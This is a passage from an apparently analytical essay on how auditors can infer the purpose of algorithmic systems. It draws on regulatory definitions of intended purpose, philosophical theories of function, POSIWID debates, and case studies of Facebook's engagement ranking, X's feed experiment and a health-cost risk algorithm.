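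Suppose instead that the company had never shown the chatbot screening CVs but had learned from its logs that some employers were using it that way. In medicine, the FDA's limit on mere knowledge does not cover products that have no approved use, so the imagined regulator would have to decide whether to extend it to the chatbot. Under the AI Act, the logs would matter less to the chatbot's original classification, because the provider must settle that before sale, but they could show which employers had changed its purpose.

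### Notice, and control of the evidence

The main argument for reading purpose from the provider's materials is that companies need to know their duties in advance. A provider can check its own brochures before launch, and its customers can read them too, but the provider has much less control over how a regulator might later interpret its customers' behaviour. Relying on the materials also restrains the regulator, who cannot classify a system as high-risk just because somebody could use it for a high-risk purpose. The Commission says, for example, that software for evaluating contract bids isn't high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of assessing an offer from a self-employed person.

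Some commenters on the American rule made this argument on constitutional grounds, saying that firms must be able to tell permitted communications from forbidden ones. The FDA replied that the law requires reasonable notice, not perfect precision, and that manufacturers had shown little difficulty with the rule over nearly seventy years. The years of dispute before the 2021 rule suggest that at least some manufacturers would disagree.

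The argument against relying on this definition is that the provider writes the evidence. AI Law Decoded describes intended purpose as a legal perimeter that the provider draws for itself. Under the Act, the provider also makes the first judgment about whether a system falls inside that perimeter, with the authorities supervising. The Commission's demand for consistency will catch a company whose marketing contradicts its other documents. It will do less about a company that keeps its documents consistent but has a salesperson suggest other uses by phone. What the salesperson says may well count as a "statement" under the Act, but someone has to have recorded it.

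The American approach is stronger for that kind of seller because the regulator can use evidence that the seller did not write for the public, though it is somewhat less predictable. Public materials can also reveal more than the company wants if an auditor compares versions. In one case, the FDA relied partly on a pattern of edits to an importer's website and blog. The importer had been deleting references to the amount of a psychoactive component in its product, and the agency treated the deletions as an attempt to hide what the product was for.

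## Purpose as what a system was selected and kept for

Regulators search a firm's memos and edits for signs of what somebody intended. The same documents can also help explain why a system is still running, which one family of philosophical theories treats as the central question about function. On these theories, a thing is for whichever of its effects explains why it is there.

### Functions from history

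The philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its shortest form in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Both effects pass (b), but only pumping passes (a), since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. In the benefits office, wrongly stopped payments pass (b), but they pass (a) only if the office keeps the program partly for the money they save.

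Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Under the formula, poisoning people would be the leak's function, which it hardly is.

Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this by requiring the right kind of ancestry, which the gas leak lacks. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives roughly two ways for a thing to have a "proper function". It has one directly if it is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and it exists because they did. It has a derived one if it was produced by a device that has that function and normally performs the function by producing things of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second way with a chameleon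 that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has worn before. The new shade has the function of camouflage because the colour-changing mechanism does. Millikan thinks intentions work like that mechanism, so a can opener of a new design is for opening cans even if it fails to open them.

Millikan accepts that her theory has an odd result. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. The result is less odd for software. Two offices could run identical copies of the benefits program, one to correct errors and the other to save money, and inspecting the code would not show which copy served which purpose.

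Beth Preston keeps Millikan's first route and drops the second, so intention has no special role. She also recognises "system functions", the causal roles that things play in their current surroundings, such as that of a dinner plate under a potted plant. Preston argues that a culture reproduces people's intentions in making and using plates along with the plates themselves, so those intentions are not an independent starting point. Something similar probably happens in offices, where a new manager who wants the benefits program to withhold more money may have learned to want it from the monthly report.

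### From dog breeding to phonographs

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues for applying this theory to made objects. She says that transferring a goal from a maker's head into an inanimate thing would take something like magic. Makers can also be wrong about what their inventions will be for. Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as an office and teaching machine and resisted its use for music.

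Defining purpose by actual use works no better. Eaton cites a survey that found only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, and most fire extinguishers never put out a fire.

She proposes selective breeding as the model. Breeders gave the Basset Hound long ears that trap scent while it tracks small game. Few Americans hunt with Bassets now, but breeders still select for the ears because people find them cute, so the same ears now have a different function. Phonograph makers likewise tried various discs, drives and pickups, and kept the ones that suited listening to music at home.

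Eaton's complaint about magic is weaker than she suggests. A person can own a hammer without the ownership changing the metal, and intended functions might work the same way. The selectors in her account have intentions too, but the account changes whose choices matter. An auditor who follows it looks past the original designers to everyone who later chose between working versions. Unlike Stafford Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does, her account excludes effects that nobody chose the system for.

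### Reading a launch decision

Software companies select among variants more as breeders do than phonograph makers did. After an A/B test, a company copies the winning variant to all its users, so the metric used to pick the winner shows what that variant was selected for.

The difficulty is that a winning version ships with all its effects, including ones that nobody wanted. Suppose the benefits office tested three changes to its program:

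| Change | Overpayments found | Money withheld | Correct payments stopped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | More | More | Same | Adopted |
| B | More | Less | Fewer | Rejected |
| C | Same | More | More | Adopted |

Change A is almost useless as evidence, because an office that wanted accuracy and an office that wanted savings would both have adopted it. In B and C the two goals conflicted, and the office chose savings both times. An auditor with a log of a thousand experiments should therefore start with the few in which the metrics moved in opposite directions.

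Launch reviews, where staff argue for or against a release, help explain the log. They may show that B was too slow to run, or that it arrived during a hiring freeze. They may also identify a guardrail, a measure that a new version must not make worse. A guardrail shows what the company refuses to give up, though not necessarily what it is trying to increase.

Rejected fixes are most informative when somebody measured their benefits and drawbacks before the managers rejected them, because the auditor then knows roughly what trade-off the managers would not accept. However, the log contains only the changes that somebody thought worth testing.

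### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced a new way of ranking its News Feed, the personalised scroll of posts where its users spent most of their time. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was changing the goal he gave product teams from relevant content to "more meaningful social interactions".

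Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice that would reduce time on the site and improve users' well-being, though he added that it would be good for the business in the long run. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less publicised motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

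Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists 15 points for replying to an event invitation, but Hagey and Horwitz list five or 30, depending on the reply. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were. It multiplied by 0.3 for strangers, so a stranger's significant comment was worth nine points. "Significant" meant at least about five words, or in some cases a photo or video, so insults and condolences could earn the same number of points.

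Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write as a result. The surveys fit the announced aim and the experiments fit the less publicised one, so the scale seems to have had both purposes from the start.

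The ranking did much of what the company needed. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that comments fell more slowly and daily users mostly increased, while time on the platform declined as predicted. Metz describes a 2019 research note that recorded gains in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The accounts may differ on time because the first covers the whole platform and the second only the feed.

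In repeated surveys that summer, many users thought their feeds had got worse. In November an internal researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the pattern extended to other publishers. A Polish political party told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. The "angry" reaction dominated many pages, according to a 2019 report that Nieman Lab (2021) describes. In line with the announced aim, users did find posts from close connections more meaningful, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed this.

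Facebook's response to proposed changes is the best evidence of what it kept the ranking for:

| Proposed change | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rely less on MSI and show more video in some countries (2018) | Accepted in 11 countries by the end of September | MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India |
| Reduce a boost for civic and health posts likely to attract comments and reshares further down a chain of shares (spring 2020) | Accepted | Tests showed less false content |
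| Extend that change to other kinds of post (April 2020) | Zuckerberg allowed testing but not a broad launch | "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" |
| Cut the "angry" reaction from 1.5 points to zero (late 2020) | Planned for about 1 October | To capture more useful interactions; staff had also asked which value was more "externally defendable" |

The first and third decisions are like changes B and C in the benefits office. Facebook relied on MSI less when MSI reduced daily use, and it put MSI first when a fix for false and divisive posts threatened to lower it. Activity on the platform therefore explains better than users' well-being why Facebook kept the ranking.

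That explanation is incomplete, because Facebook did accept the fix for civic and health posts. In August 2021 it also began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Those changes may have reduced engagement only slightly, or the company may have been willing to accept a larger loss on sensitive subjects. Zuckerberg's condition also left room for a broad launch if the loss turned out to be small.

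Facebook rejected the Journal's account. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of attributing "egregiously false motives" to the company's leaders and staff. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which may be true but is irrelevant to why Facebook kept the ranking. A better answer came from Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, who said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company employed a team to limit the damage.

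Selection theory partly supports Backstrom. Nothing in these decisions suggests that Facebook kept the ranking because it made people angry. The company wanted comments, and anger was an effective way for publishers and parties to get them. The anger was a side effect, even though Facebook knew about it and sometimes declined to accept the tradeoffs of removing it.

### What the court cases added

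Since 2025, several courts have heard evidence about what Meta, Facebook's parent company, selects for. The evidence covers launch criteria and company goals, but most of it concerns Instagram, so it can't establish why Meta kept the News Feed ranking.

In the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case, Zuckerberg said he didn't want a team to ship a variant just because people spent 20 more seconds on it, according to techyes' *Meta doesn't 'optimize directly' for time spent on its platform*. An auditor could check that against the experiment log by looking for shipped variants that increased time spent but did worse on other measures.

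Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026 that increasing time on Instagram was not Meta's goal. When he was shown internal documents that seemed to contradict his earlier testimony to Congress, he said the company used to have goals tied to time and had deliberately moved to "utility", according to Education Week (2026). Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes documents that set goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier. In a separate federal case in Oakland, the exhibits include a 2016 email that gives Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The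 Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

These documents are strong evidence that time spent was a goal in the mid-2010s, as Zuckerberg largely concedes, but much weaker evidence about the present. In August 2026, a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury that Instagram does not optimise for time spent because doing so would make its advertisements less lucrative (MLex, 2026). The executive was defending Meta against the claim that it had designed Instagram to be addictive. If the testimony is accurate, though, it suggests that Meta chooses between versions of Instagram at least partly for their effect on advertising revenue.

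The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a New Mexico court that Meta had used the term "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and had misled users, according to Hughes (2026), in *For Meta, 'meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*. The points scale supports the claim about engagement, but whether the term misled users depends on what they took it to mean. The television station KOAA reported on a plaintiffs' brief, unsealed in November 2025, in which staff described a company that "maintained their focus on growth" despite knowing of harm to teenagers. An auditor can use such testimony to work out which decisions to look for, but the plaintiffs chose the passages, and an employee's impression of priorities is less precise than a single test in which growth and safety conflicted.

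### Proxies, new systems and inertia

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles court that he believes people will use something more if it is valuable to them. A manager who believes this can select for use and sincerely claim to be selecting for value. But the A/B test measures only use, so a version that raises use by annoying people wins just as easily as one that raises it by helping them.

Managers select the metric that is used to select versions of the system. The versions therefore have the function of raising the metric. To find out what the metric is for, the auditor needs to see what managers did when they learned that it no longer tracked what it was supposed to. In early 2019 Facebook's ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer effective for "growing sessions" (visits to the site), so the team was judging MSI by its effect on visits. Yet a year later Zuckerberg was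 still using MSI as a condition for launching changes. He may have valued it for some other reason, or the company may have got used to it.

A new system has no history of this kind. Preston would say it has no proper function yet, while Millikan would derive one from its designers' intentions. Eaton doubts that anything is entirely new, since even the phonograph built on earlier machines. Software usually has some history before its public release. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of the MSI scale on some users before launch. If Facebook launched the scale because those trial versions had increased comments, the scale already had a function by Millikan's first route. If a company releases the first version of a system without comparing it with anything, the auditor should leave the selected function blank, but can report what the designers intended and,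 as the ICE theory requires, whether they had grounds for expecting it to work.

Inertia is a harder problem. Suppose the benefits program survives for ten years because it is so tangled that nobody dares to remove it. Wright's formula would make being tangled its function, just as it made poisoning people the function of the leak. Eaton's version gives a more sensible answer. On that version, the Basset's ears are for cuteness only while breeders keep choosing them, so the program's last known function is the one for which somebody last actually chose it. An auditor should give the date of that choice.

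Annual budget approvals are poor evidence that an office chose again to keep a program, since managers often renew a whole department's software without considering alternatives. Keeping the program when its contract expires or when the office moves to new computers is better evidence, because the office could easily have dropped it then. The declined fix falls in between, since a shortage of engineers could explain it.

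### Selection by managers and selection by training

Managers choose whole products, but training is also something like selection. Butlin argues that training preserves the combinations of a model's weights that have the right effects and modifies the others, much as natural selection preserves useful traits. Features inside a model can therefore have functions that no person gave them.

His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it develops a pattern of internal activity that accompanies pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights that connect this pattern to the answer "panda", because those weights make correct answers more likely.

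If the benefits program has an internal pattern that responds to irregular wages, training presumably preserved it because it helped predict what reviewers had written in old case files. The managers never saw the pattern and kept the program based on reports about money. Since training used labels and the managers used budgets, evidence about why training preserved the pattern is not evidence about why the managers kept the program. Similarly, a model that predicts comments could be part of a feed that Facebook's managers keep for its effect on daily use, even if the model itself was not selected for keeping people on the site.

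Butlin also distinguishes having a function from having a goal. He reserves goals for systems whose learning takes account of how their outputs affect what happens next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score, could learn to make a move that gained nothing at once but led to more points later. The image classifier AlexNet could not learn this way, because its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. By this standard, a model trained only to predict comments from past records has parts with functions but no goal. A model trained on rewards for keeping a user active over many visits might also have a goal.

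*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues against using training history to decide what a model's internal states represent and proposes using "deployment functions" instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, and a part of the system has one if it contributes to that. So a chatbot trained to predict the next word can have the function of answering factual questions. A part can have a function even if nobody knows how it works. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because of minerals the Romans knew nothing about, but on this view the minerals still had a function because they helped make the concrete durable, as the Romans wanted.

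The main argument for the proposal is that researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know how the parts help or hinder the job people now use it for, which may differ from what training rewarded. That seems right for an engineer trying to repair the benefits program. If the irregular-wages pattern causes the program to stop correct payments, the pattern is failing at the office's task, however well it predicts the old files. But someone who wants to know why the pattern is there still needs the training history.

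Deployment functions also raise the same problem as intentions in large organisations, because departments can want different things from the same system. A pattern can be a malfunction for a fraud unit that wants to find overpayments, yet work perfectly for a finance department that wants a smaller bill.

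## Purpose as what a system does

When a fraud unit and a finance department want different things from one program, an auditor might set aside what they want and look at what the program does. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, made this a principle: the purpose of a system is what it does (often shortened to POSIWID). Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Harish's *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* quotes Beer's argument that there is "no point in claiming" that a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do.

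Beer illustrated the idea in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) with a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that other things on his car broke before the first part arrived. He guessed that the company saw this as a way to tie up less money in parts, but to him it was a system for not supplying them. Beer accepted that such descriptions might be absurd, but thought they supported his view that observers attribute purposes to systems. If he was right, an auditor can't use the dictum to find a single real purpose, because the company and its customer can both apply it correctly and still disagree.

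### Causal roles

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives a more exact account of function that also leaves intentions out. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to something the larger system can do. The function of x in a system s is to do F, relative to an explanation of how s manages to do G, if:

(a) x can do F in s, and
(b) the explanation adequately accounts for s's capacity to do G, partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F.

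The program's causal role depends on the choice of G. If an auditor wants to explain how the benefits office corrects its payments, the program's role is to pick out claims worth checking. If the auditor wants to explain how the office stays within its budget, its role is to hold money back.

Critics think this account counts too many effects as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's control of the flow, so under this account it seems to have a function. Millikan objects that the account cannot distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping. Cummins replies that no objective line separates functions from other effects, and that the distinction depends on what people want to explain. He adds that such an explanation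 is worth giving only when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's capacity and different in kind, which probably rules out the dirt as an example.

Cummins also accepts that a part does not have the causal role of doing something it cannot do. A program that cannot detect dishonesty from typing speed does not have that role in the office, even though its vendor meant it to. In a footnote, he lists "complex computers" among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to diverge.

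Cummins and Beer agree so far, but Beer assigns purposes to whole systems, while Cummins assigns functions to parts. Cummins also denies that a function, in his sense, explains why the thing is there. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, where local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is its function, but nobody put it there for that. An auditor who has worked out the program's causal role in the budget has therefore learned how the office saves money, but not whether anyone wanted to save it that way. Beer's word "purpose" makes it easy to assume that someone did.

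### A rule for studying systems, and an accusation

Some people take the dictum as advice to understand a system by watching what it does rather than relying on what its owners say it is supposed to do. Beer seems to have meant something like this. In a 2001 speech quoted in *POSIWID*, an essay on cybernetics, he called the dictum a "bald fact" and a better starting point than "familiar attributions of good intention". This advice is hard to object to. An engineer who wants to know why payments are late should check whether the program really sends held claims to an investigator, rather than rely on the manual. But an observer who sets intentions aside is not justified in concluding that someone intended the result.

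Other people use the dictum to infer motives. Dash (2024) writes in *Systems* that "the machine is never broken", so when innocent people who cannot afford bail are held in deadly conditions, the system is doing what somebody designed it to do. He thinks people waste effort supporting bad institutions in the hope that they will improve, when they should press those in authority to want something else.

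As an argument, it needs roughly these steps:

1. The system keeps producing some effect.
2. The people in charge know that it does.
3. They could stop it.
4. They have chosen not to.
5. People who knowingly allow an effect that they could stop want that effect.

The conclusion is that the effect is the system's purpose. Dash mostly goes straight from the first step to the conclusion, but the argument fails if any of the other steps is false.

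### Hospitals, buses and spies

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the dictum in 2025 with a set of counterexamples, and answered his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One example is a cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients. The failures persist and the hospital knows about them, but it lacks the money and medicine to cure everyone, so step 3 is false.

One reader insisted that the hospital really is designed to cure 66 per cent, given its constraints. Alexander replied that the hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more people, and that if the cure rate were about to reach 70 per cent, it would fire anyone who proposed a way to bring it back to 66. Both responses are what we would expect if the hospital's purpose were to cure as many people as possible, rather than to cure two-thirds. This is probably the best argument in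 the dispute. Auditors can apply it by checking whether a proposed purpose helps predict what people do when their options change.

New York's buses emit carbon dioxide. The city knows this and could stop it by parking the buses, so the first four steps hold. Step 5 fails because the city tolerates the emissions to provide transport. Alexander imagines a rival department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as it can, though people sometimes travel by riding motorcycles along its pipes. Both departments emit carbon dioxide and move people. Explaining how they differ requires the distinction between a purpose and a side effect, which the dictum rules out.

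Step 2 can fail when an organisation does not know what is wrong with it. British intelligence did badly against Communism in the 1940s and 1950s partly because some of its staff, including leaders, were Soviet spies. Results improved when other people replaced them.

Step 4 assumes that the people in charge can choose as a single group, but a large institution can easily produce a result that none of the groups inside it wanted. One of Alexander's readers argued that his government had raised house prices on purpose to benefit owners. Alexander lists other causes of high prices in his own country, including residents who want a quiet suburb, environmentalists protecting empty land and opponents of gentrification. He adds that if owners cared mainly about prices, they would support rules that allow taller buildings, since those usually raise the value of land, but mostly they don't.

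Beer's own reason also has a counterexample. Iran's intelligence agency keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, yet Alexander thinks it is still useful to say that stopping it is the agency's purpose, because anyone who knows this can predict that the agency will question security staff and try to intercept messages. A defender of Beer could answer that questioning staff is also something the agency does. That seems fair, but it changes the dictum, since the observer now infers purpose from the agency's efforts rather than its results.

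### Replies from the dictum's defenders

Aashish Reddy argues in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...* that hospitals and armies are bad test cases because they struggle against hard constraints. He thinks the dictum works better where incentives produce the outcome. Leaders of a civil service may say that it exists to deliver rapid change, but if it rewards caution and slowness, its results are a better guide to its purpose than their speeches. It would have produced something else if it had been set up differently. Reddy thus concedes the hospital example and in effect makes step 3 a condition that the observer has to check first.

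Reddy also objects to treating "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms. Individuals have goals, and the founders, leaders and staff of an institution usually have different ones. He doubts that the institution's purpose could be "some muddled average" that nobody holds as a goal. This is a problem for anyone who equates purpose with intention, and it also arises in the benefits office example.

His own example of a thermostat suggests a better rule than the slogan. A thermostat clicks, uses electricity and keeps a room warm, but after a disturbance it restores only the temperature. An auditor could look for the same pattern in an organisation. Suppose the benefits office repaired its program, the savings fell, and managers lowered the threshold until the savings came back. Their response would be far better evidence of what they wanted than the savings alone.

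Another reader defended Beer by arguing that consultants often meet managers who protect a failing system by restating its aims, and that the dictum is a way to silence them. Managers who know the outcomes and carry on, the reader argued, have tacitly accepted those outcomes as the system's real purpose. Alexander doubts that anyone really defends a system by citing its good intentions, though he may be too generous to managers. But accepting an outcome is different from aiming at it, as the bus example shows.

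Leah Libresco Sargeant offered a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which can permit an act with a bad effect if the agent intends that effect neither as an end nor as a means. She asked whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good without the bad, as the cancer hospital would. Alexander liked the test but asked whose answer counts. In a charity with a highly paid chief executive, the board, donors and junior staff might all want to pay the chief executive nothing, while the chief executive refused.

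### When an effect is evidence of purpose

An effect is still evidence of purpose when it persists and the people in charge know about it, could easily avoid it, and benefit from it.

Persistence helps rule out accidents, but it is only weak evidence of purpose, and a system can have a purpose without producing lasting effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on defining intention for AI agents, summarises criteria for intent in algorithms, including that intent does not depend on success. An auditor who looks only at lasting effects will therefore miss aims that failed. Short-lived effects can also be deliberate. The benefits office lowered its threshold for only one quarter, but someone must have decided to do it.

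Knowledge matters because nobody can intend a result they did not foresee, but foreseeing a result is not enough to show intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a visitor to the dentist who expects pain but does not go for the pain. Criminal law sometimes treats a foreseen side effect as intended anyway, under the name of oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) argues for including it in formal definitions, since a narrow definition can allow unacceptable outcomes to be labelled as unintended side effects. That is a good reason to hold managers responsible for wrongful stops they knew about, but it does not show that they wanted the stops. The difference matters in practice because only managers who wanted the stops would turn down a free fix.

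An auditor can usually learn the most from how much the operator would have to sacrifice or risk to avoid the effect. If it would be a lot, the operator's refusal shows what it values more than preventing the harm. Zuckerberg's condition for launching changes to the News Feed showed how much he valued the metric, not that he wanted false posts. If it would be almost nothing and the operator still refuses, the most likely remaining explanations are that it values the effect itself or that nobody got round to preventing it. However, outsiders tend to underestimate what avoiding the effect would involve, as changing even one line can be frightening in a program that nobody fully understands.

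Benefit is the weakest of the four conditions on its own, because nearly every effect of a large system benefits somebody. Fires give fire departments work, but as Alexander points out, abolishing the departments would not reduce the number of fires. The benefit also has to reach the people who make the decision. Money saved by the benefits office might go back to the treasury without helping the office's managers.

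In the benefits office, the wrongful stops continue every month. The managers have known about them at least since the engineer proposed the fix, and the stops help with the budget. An auditor still needs to know how much work the fix would have taken, and should ask to see the engineer's estimate. The managers would need to explain why they refused a fix that took two days, but refusing to rebuild the program would be only weak evidence of the system's purpose.

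### The experiment on X's feed

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while the "For you" tab used an algorithm to reorder those posts and add others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each one to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. Participants took part for an average of seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

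About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure two changes at once. They compared people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched it off with people who kept it. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
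|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The shift is modest, though fairly large for seven weeks of a different setting. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

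The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that the feed changed whom people followed. Those who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already added. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says that this explains the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues say only that it helps explain it, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that no survey captured. Either way, an auditor should be careful with tests that turn a system off. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election did this and found no effect on political attitudes, but that does not rule out an earlier effect that persisted.

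The experiment is good evidence that the feed moved some users' opinions to the right. Anyone who infers motives from effects would conclude that X ran the feed for that purpose, and the company's owner, Elon Musk, did endorse Trump about a year later. But a feed that only maximised engagement could have had the same effect. Through a browser extension, some participants shared the first 100 posts that each feed offered them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, against 2,800 in the chronological one. If conservative activists wrote posts that drew more reactions, the algorithm could have promoted them without using any information about politics. (Some of the gap in likes may be the algorithm's own doing, since posts that it shows to more people collect more likes.)

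The details of the feed point both ways:

- Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts only 3 per cent more likely, which fits a political aim.
- The algorithm raised conservative posts as a share of political content even for Democrats, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. That also fits a political aim, unless Democrats were replying to those posts in anger.
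- Posts from liberal activists became more common too, by about as many percentage points as posts from conservative ones. A company trying to push users to the right would have little reason to do this.
- Posts from conservative and liberal news outlets both fell by more than half, which is also odd if the aim was to help conservatives.

On balance this looks more like engagement than politics, and other research tends to support this. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) studied real users' feeds from before the company changed its name, and concluded that right-leaning accounts may have gained exposure because they posted more agitating content or received attention from the platform's owner. The owner's attention fits either explanation, since it brings reactions that an engagement algorithm would reward but could also be a sign of his favour. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate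 Faster?* (2026) reviews audits that found X amplifying emotional, toxic and divisive posts, including divisive content that users said they did not want.

Of the four conditions, the political effect meets persistence reasonably well. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the feed favouring right-wing content under Twitter's previous owners. Musk's politics therefore probably didn't create the tilt, but he could have kept it because he liked it. That research came out in 2022, so X's managers could have known about the tilt, though not necessarily about its effect on opinions. Those in charge plausibly benefited on either account, because engagement helps to sell advertising and conservative opinions suited the owner. Nobody outside the company knows what X would have lost by removing the tilt.

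More experiments on users would not fill that gap. Formal methods of inferring an objective from behaviour have the same problem when two objectives predict the same feed. X's published code might rule out an explicit political rule, but not a political reason for leaving the ranking alone. X's launch decisions would help more. If X had rejected a version of the feed that raised engagement and removed the tilt, engagement could not explain the decision.

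## The objective written into labels and rewards

A computer cannot maximise "engagement" until somebody decides what to count. Facebook's engineers counted comments and reactions, giving each a set number of points. Developers of a predictive model make the same kind of decision when they choose its label. Labels and rewards show the specified objective directly, but they are much weaker evidence of why somebody chose them, which people tend to argue about once a label turns out to be wrong.

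### From words to a number

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, distinguishes a construct, which is the thing people want to measure, from the procedure that turns it into a number. For example, a team that wants to predict a construct such as the toxicity of online comments might show each comment to five people and label it toxic if at least three find it rude. The team can then honestly say that its program detects toxicity, but the program predicts whether most raters would find a comment rude.

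The purpose can change at several points between its statement in words and the finished system, starting with the label. For example, the benefits program's label leaves out underpayments. According to the textbook, more data can't fix a poor label.

The choice of training cases matters too. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) analyses how problems such as biased case selection and the effects of earlier interventions combine. For example, if a hospital gave a patient extra nursing and she stayed well, her record looks like that of a patient who never needed it.

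The weights on an objective's terms can also change the purpose, and so can the threshold for acting on a score. Suppose the benefits program's scores are accurate probabilities and the office stops payments at 0.6. The office then accepts that about four in ten of its borderline stops will be mistaken. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut that to about one in ten without changing the model.

### Cost in place of illness

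American health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial software to rank patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product and found that it predicted how much a patient's care would cost rather than how ill the patient was.

They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. The software predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that used the case to test a method for detecting bad labels. The software was therefore predicting costs, as its developers had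 trained it to do.

Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on other patients who were equally ill. For example, two people might have the same badly controlled diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get appointments and costs $7,000. A program that forecasts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient lower for extra help, although she probably has more to gain from it.

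An auditor who checked the software only against its own label would have found nothing wrong. Many standard fairness tests do just that, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that they can be meaningless or misleading when the label is the source of the discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a second measure of health to compare with the score.

The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The estimate assumes that equal scores would mean equal illness, which no replacement label is likely to achieve completely. It also comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit the researchers stated, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

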